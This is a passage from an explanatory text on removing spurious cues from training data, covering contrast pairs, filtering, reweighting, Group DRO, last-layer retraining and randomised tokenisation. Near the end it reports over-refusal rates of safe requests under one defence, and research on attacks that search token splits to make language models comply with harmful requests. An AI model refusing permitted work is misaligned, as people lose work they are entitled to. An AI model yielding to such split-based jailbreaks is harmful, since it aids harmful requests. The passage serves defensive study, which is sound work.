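Rewriting was less effective because it only partly closed the gap. On Amazon, for example, it raised the overlap from 25% to 46%. The new words can also change what a review says. Baillargeon and Lamontagne conclude that rewriting helped both collections at an overlap of 50% or less, but their figures show a slight drop for Yelp at 50%. Each figure comes from one training run, so that drop may be chance. Rewriting has the advantage of still working when the two classes have no lengths in common.

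### Collecting pairs that differ only in content

Matching the classes on length leaves their other differences in place. Training on pairs like those in contrast sets can remove many of them at once. If changing one word reverses a review's sentiment, both versions have the same topic, style and length, so a model can't use any of these to tell them apart.

Program code often comes with such pairs, a function before and after a repair, so nobody has to write them. When Bian and colleagues removed only the repaired versions from BigVul's training data, the share of test pairs that CodeBERT ranked correctly fell from 60.2% to 47.8%.

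Paired examples can introduce a new cue if the edits that create them follow a pattern. Repairing a function usually makes it longer, so a model could learn to rely on length. If a writer makes every negative review by inserting "not", the model could learn to rely on that word. The builder therefore has to check for systematic differences between the two halves of the pairs, and vary the kind and direction of the edits.

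### Filtering out examples that a cue solves

If nobody can write new examples, the builder can train a classifier on the cue alone and remove some of the examples it gets right. Removing all of them would leave a pattern that a model could still exploit. If 950 of 1,000 examples agree with the cue and 50 conflict with it, removing the 950 leaves only examples where the cue points to the wrong label, and a model could get them all right by reversing the cue. Keeping 50 of each kind avoids this but discards 90% of the data.

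Filtering can also distort the task. If the classifier used for filtering has access to some of the content, it will remove clear examples along with those that can be solved using the cue. The remaining examples are unusually ambiguous, and many may be mislabelled, because a classifier's predictions tend not to match wrong labels. If 20 of the original 1,000 labels are wrong and filtering leaves 100 examples, up to a fifth of the new dataset could be mislabelled.

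A model trained on the filtered data may also do slightly worse on ordinary inputs, where the cue helps. The builder has to decide whether that loss is worth better accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer.

### Varying padding, format and token splits at random

Software can change some properties of an input without changing the right answer. Examples are the file format, the template around a question, the position of an object against a plain background, and the way a tokenizer splits a word. Choosing such a property at random for every example, from the same distribution for each class, breaks its link with the label. Choosing it again each time the model sees the example also makes it harder for the model to memorise which value goes with which example.

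Random padding is less thorough, because it adds to the original length instead of replacing it. Suppose every complaint has 150 tokens and every positive review 50, and the developer adds between 0 and 200 tokens of neutral text to each. Positive reviews now have 50 to 250 tokens and complaints 150 to 350. The best rule based on length is still right 75% of the time, down from 100%. Padding each review to a length drawn independently of its class would remove the difference in total length, but a model that can tell the filler from the review could still use the original length.

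### What balancing leaves behind

Balancing each cue separately does not balance their combinations. In the earlier experiment with code words, neither word predicted the label alone, but together they determined it. Balancing all combinations quickly becomes impossible as the number of cues grows. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels produce 2,048 groups, so even 100,000 examples would average only 49 per group, and many groups would probably be empty. Balancing every possible combination of words would require each text to appear equally often with every label, so a network could not learn to predict the label from the text.

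Selecting examples to control one cue can create another by chance. Delzer and Bender reduced CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, to 1,000 images to set the link between hair colour and gender precisely. When they grouped the images by what a trained network responded to, the groups often followed background colour instead of gender. This suggests background colour had become linked to hair colour in the smaller set. In a set of tissue images, a black bar covered part of some pictures, all of them in the healthy class.

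### Choosing a smaller training set

Developers also select data for reasons unrelated to cues. For example, they may train on a small representative subset, called a *coreset*, to reduce computation. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects reliance on cues in ten datasets. One common method trains a preliminary model and calls an example difficult if the model's predicted probabilities are far from the correct label. Examples that conflict with the cue tend to be difficult for a model that uses it, so keeping only the easiest examples removes most of the conflicting ones.

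The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Random subset | Groups as equal as possible | Most difficult | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

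The most difficult examples gave a better result than a random subset on six of the ten datasets, the same result on one and a worse result on three, including both text datasets. Keeping the most difficult examples is therefore not a safe general rule.

Keeping the most difficult examples is even less safe when the subset is very small. These examples then had the weakest link between cue and label, but models trained on them could have lower worst-group accuracy than models trained on random examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues suspected that the kind of example matters as well as the number from each group. On two datasets, they took the same number of examples from each group and compared several ways of choosing them. Choosing the most difficult examples within each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and often worse. Very difficult examples include labelling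 errors and untypical cases, and leaving out the most difficult 3% improved some of the worst results.

Scores based on how unusual an example looks to a pretrained network were barely related to the cue on the more realistic datasets. Selecting examples by these scores is less likely to strengthen a cue by accident, but it doesn't weaken the cue. Average accuracy is a poor guide here because it stayed high on small random subsets of Waterbirds while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

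### Giving conflicting examples more weight

A developer can give conflicting examples more weight instead of discarding agreeing ones. In the two-feature model from earlier, the cue $x_1$ matches the label in 95% of examples and the content feature is $x_2 = 0.3y$. The two groups have equal total weight if each agreeing example gets a weight of $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$ and each conflicting one gets a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$.

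At the start, the weighted average of $yx_1$ is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and that of $yx_2$ is still 0.3. One step at a learning rate of 1 therefore gives

$$w_1 = 0, \qquad w_2 = 0.15.$$

Every example now has a margin of $0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.045$, so the model is right on both groups after one step. Without the weights, it needed about 260 steps. The two groups' margins stay equal, so their effects on the cue's weight keep cancelling.

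The drawback is that a few examples now determine much of the result. With these weights, 100 examples estimate an average about as precisely as 19 equally weighted ones. A mislabelled example in the small group also does 19 times as much damage as one in the large group.

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for

$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\big],$$

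the model weights $\theta$ for which the highest average loss of any group $g$ is as low as possible. After one ordinary step in the two-feature example, the loss is 0.48 for agreeing examples and 0.92 for conflicting ones, so training would now concentrate on the conflicting group. In practice, the method Sagawa and colleagues introduced updates the model on all groups and gradually gives more weight to those with high losses.

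This does not stop a large network from memorising the conflicting examples. Once it has, their loss is close to zero, so weighting that loss more heavily makes little difference. Delzer and Bender explain that Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early and used strong *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ a constant, to compensate for the network's tendency to do worse on new data from small groups. The addition is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

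### Subtracting what the cue predicts

Another method trains the main model together with a model that receives only the cue. Bian and colleagues describe the general idea: the cue-only model accounts for what the cue can predict, and developers use only the main model afterwards. In a common version for two classes, training uses the sum of the two scores,

$$f_{\text{total}}(x) = f_{\text{main}}(x) + f_{\text{cue}}(a), \qquad f_{\text{cue}}(a) = \log\frac{P(y=+1 \mid a)}{P(y=-1 \mid a)}.$$

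In the two-feature example, the cue-only score is $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ in the direction of the cue. Before the main model has learned anything, each agreeing example already has a margin of 2.94 and pushes the weights with a force of only 0.05. Each conflicting example has a margin of −2.94 and a force of 0.95. The average push on the main model's cue weight is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0,$$

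while both groups still push its content weight upwards.

The subtraction is exact if the cue and the content are independent among examples with the same label and the main model learns the statistically best score. Real training can subtract too much. As the content weight grows in this example, the conflicting examples start to affect the cue weight more than the agreeing ones do. After very long training, the main model's cue weight settles near −1.47, whereas ordinary training leaves it near +1.47. Once the developer removes the cue-only model, the main model therefore treats the cue as evidence against the label it usually accompanies, although it still gets every example right here.

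The developer doesn't need to sort examples into groups, but does need to know the cue well enough to build a model that uses only the cue. If that model also has access to content, it will subtract some of the content too.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the content and simply given the cue too much weight in its final layer. *Deep feature reweighting*, introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps all earlier layers fixed and retrains the last one on a set $B$ with equally many examples from each group:

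$$\min_w \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\big(w^\top h(x),\, y\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the fixed layers produce and $w$ contains the final layer's weights. Training $w$ alone is fast and needs cue labels only for the balanced set, but it can't help if the fixed layers have discarded the content.

The balanced set should preferably consist of examples the network hasn't trained on. If the network has memorised them, it already classifies them correctly with high confidence, so retraining has almost no error to correct.

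### How the methods compare when conflicting examples are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that use explanations of what a network responds to. They tested them on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of the versions had only 800 training images, with eight in each of the smallest groups. Every method started from the same network, already trained on the skewed data.

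The explanation-based methods work as follows:

- **P-ClArC** estimates the direction that stands for the cue inside the network, from images with and without it, and removes that component. Fein and colleagues corrected reward models in a similar way.
- **RR-ClArC** estimates the same kind of direction $v$ and trains the network further with a penalty on $(\nabla f \cdot v)^2$, which is large when moving along the direction changes the output.
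- **CFKD** uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label, often as a new conflicting example.

These are the averages over the nine versions, with correct cue labels for the methods that need them:

| Method | Cue labels needed | Average over groups | Worst group |
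|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | for a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | for all training and validation images | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | for a representative sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | for a representative sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | none, but it needs a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD has the best averages, but it had an advantage in the comparison because its teacher was a network that the researchers had trained on an unskewed version of the data. In practice, a human expert would have to judge the altered pictures, and larger datasets produce more pictures to judge. CFKD also required the most computation, and on one set of tissue images it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

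The design put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. For eight of the nine versions, the balanced set used for retraining contained only 32 images, all from the original training data, and most of the networks already classified them perfectly. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the balanced set had 93 images per group, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method.

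*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports more favourable results for the simpler methods, with reweighting, resampling and Group DRO all reaching consistently high worst-group accuracy across its benchmarks. The number of conflicting examples may explain much of the disagreement, since earlier successes with Group DRO and last-layer retraining involved hundreds of examples in the smallest groups.

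Missing cue labels are a serious obstacle. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, a tool that groups images by which parts influenced the network's answer. It worked reliably only for the simplest cue, background brightness, and produced no usable labels for gender. On the follicle images, using SpRAy's labels instead of the correct ones reduced RR-ClArC's average over groups from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

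Choosing settings was also unreliable. Most validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups, so measured accuracy for those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A developer with so few conflicting examples would probably do better to collect more of them than to try another training method.

### Training on the order within a pair

Group DRO and reweighting compare different examples and ignore which ones form a pair. Bian and colleagues made direct use of pairs in CFVul, the method behind their detector that takes a function's length $L$ as a separate input. The detector is based on CodeBERT but reads the whole function in overlapping windows. For a flawed function $x^+$ and its repaired version $x^-$, part of the training loss is

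$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big), \qquad \Delta = f(x^+, \bar L) - f(x^-, \bar L),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average of the two versions' lengths on a logarithmic scale. This loss is small only if the flawed version has the higher score. When the finished model examines a new function, it averages its estimates over a fixed set of lengths, so the actual length can't enter through the separate input.

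| Method | Share of repair pairs ranked in the right order |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, ordinary training | 41.9% |
| Reweighting by length band | 39.2% |
| Group DRO over length bands | 44.1% |
| CFVul | 59.4% |
| CFVul without the loss for pairs | 39.0% |

The loss for pairs accounts for most of the gain. Learning that the two versions differ isn't enough. An existing method that pushed the model's internal representations of them apart, without specifying which should score higher, ranked fewer than 40% of pairs correctly.

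The gain came with a drop in F1 for finding flawed functions, from 0.225 to 0.193. Giving the loss for pairs two and a half times as much weight put 64.3% of pairs in the right order, but F1 fell to 0.154 and the model became worse at telling flawed from sound functions of similar length. CFVul also doesn't remove the shortcut completely. Inserting harmless comments into a flawed function still raised its score in most pairs, presumably because the model can also detect length from the code itself.

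### Large language models

Nobody can balance the training data of a large language model for every possible cue. Developers can instead choose a change that should never affect the answer and train the model to answer the same way with or without it. The way text is split into tokens suits this approach because software can change the split without changing the text.

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. Trained on the usual token splits, the model was 94.0% accurate, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the test used random splits. Trained on random splits, it was 96.2% accurate on the usual splits and lost only 0.6 points on random ones.

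The method for choosing splits matters most when an attacker looks for the worst one. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly divides a token into two smaller tokens, so it can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore also chose uniformly among all splits with a given number of pieces. When an attacker chose the splits, accuracy was 6.1% after ordinary training and 69.6% after training with this method.

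Running the trained model takes no more compute than before. Putting ten examples with random splits in the prompt of a larger Llama model, without further training, helped much less. The tests covered only question answering, so it's unclear how well the method works for writing longer texts.

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) argue for varying how words are split into tokens in the prompt but not in the answer. If the answers in training have random splits, the model also has to predict which split comes next. For a word with four equally likely splits, this adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the lowest loss the model can reach, although the choice of split carries no information about the content. Random splits in the prompt leave the lowest possible loss unchanged. Training on answers with random splits can also make a model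 write unusual splits itself.

Their method is a form of *consistency training*. An unchanged copy of the model reads the prompt with its usual split $t_c$ and writes an answer $y$. The model in training reads the same prompt with another split $t_i$ and learns to minimize

$$\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t_i, y_{<j})\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's prediction $\pi_\theta$ is from the copy's prediction $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at each token $j$ of the answer. The method needs no human-written answers.

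Wolf and colleagues tested it against attacks that search for a split at which a model complies with a harmful request. These are the results for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Successful attacks | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Model's own answers, usual splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% |
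| Random prompt splits, supplied answers | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency training with the formula above | 2.0% | 6.8% |

Consistency training lowered accuracy somewhat on general benchmarks, and the altered prompts had 3.6 times as many tokens on average. The training data also had to include harmful requests, because 31.5% of attacks still succeeded when it had only harmless ones. On a smaller Llama model, generating more splits of fewer prompts did not make up for the missing prompts. This version of the training also made two of the three models tested more vulnerable to a different kind of attack, which adds text to the prompt.

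Familiar wording is harder to vary this way. A program can split the same text into tokens in many ways without changing the right answer, but someone has to check that a reworded puzzle still has the same solution.

### An order of work for a dataset builder

1. Write down what determines the right answer, then list properties that should not matter, such as length, source, format and author.
2. Have the same people or sources produce every class where possible, under the same instructions.
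3. Collect a few hundred examples and train classifiers on the listed properties alone, while changing the instructions is still cheap.
4. Randomise the properties that software can replace. Match the classes on the others, then repeat the cue-only tests to look for new cues.
5. Collect pairs or additional conflicting examples for the cues that remain, and reserve enough for validation and testing. With 100 independent examples in a group, the standard error of its accuracy is at most 5 points.
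6. Record the known cues for each example, and keep the examples removed by matching or filtering so that others can check the choice.
7. Train an ordinary model and a reweighted one, and compare their worst-group accuracy before trying a more complicated method.
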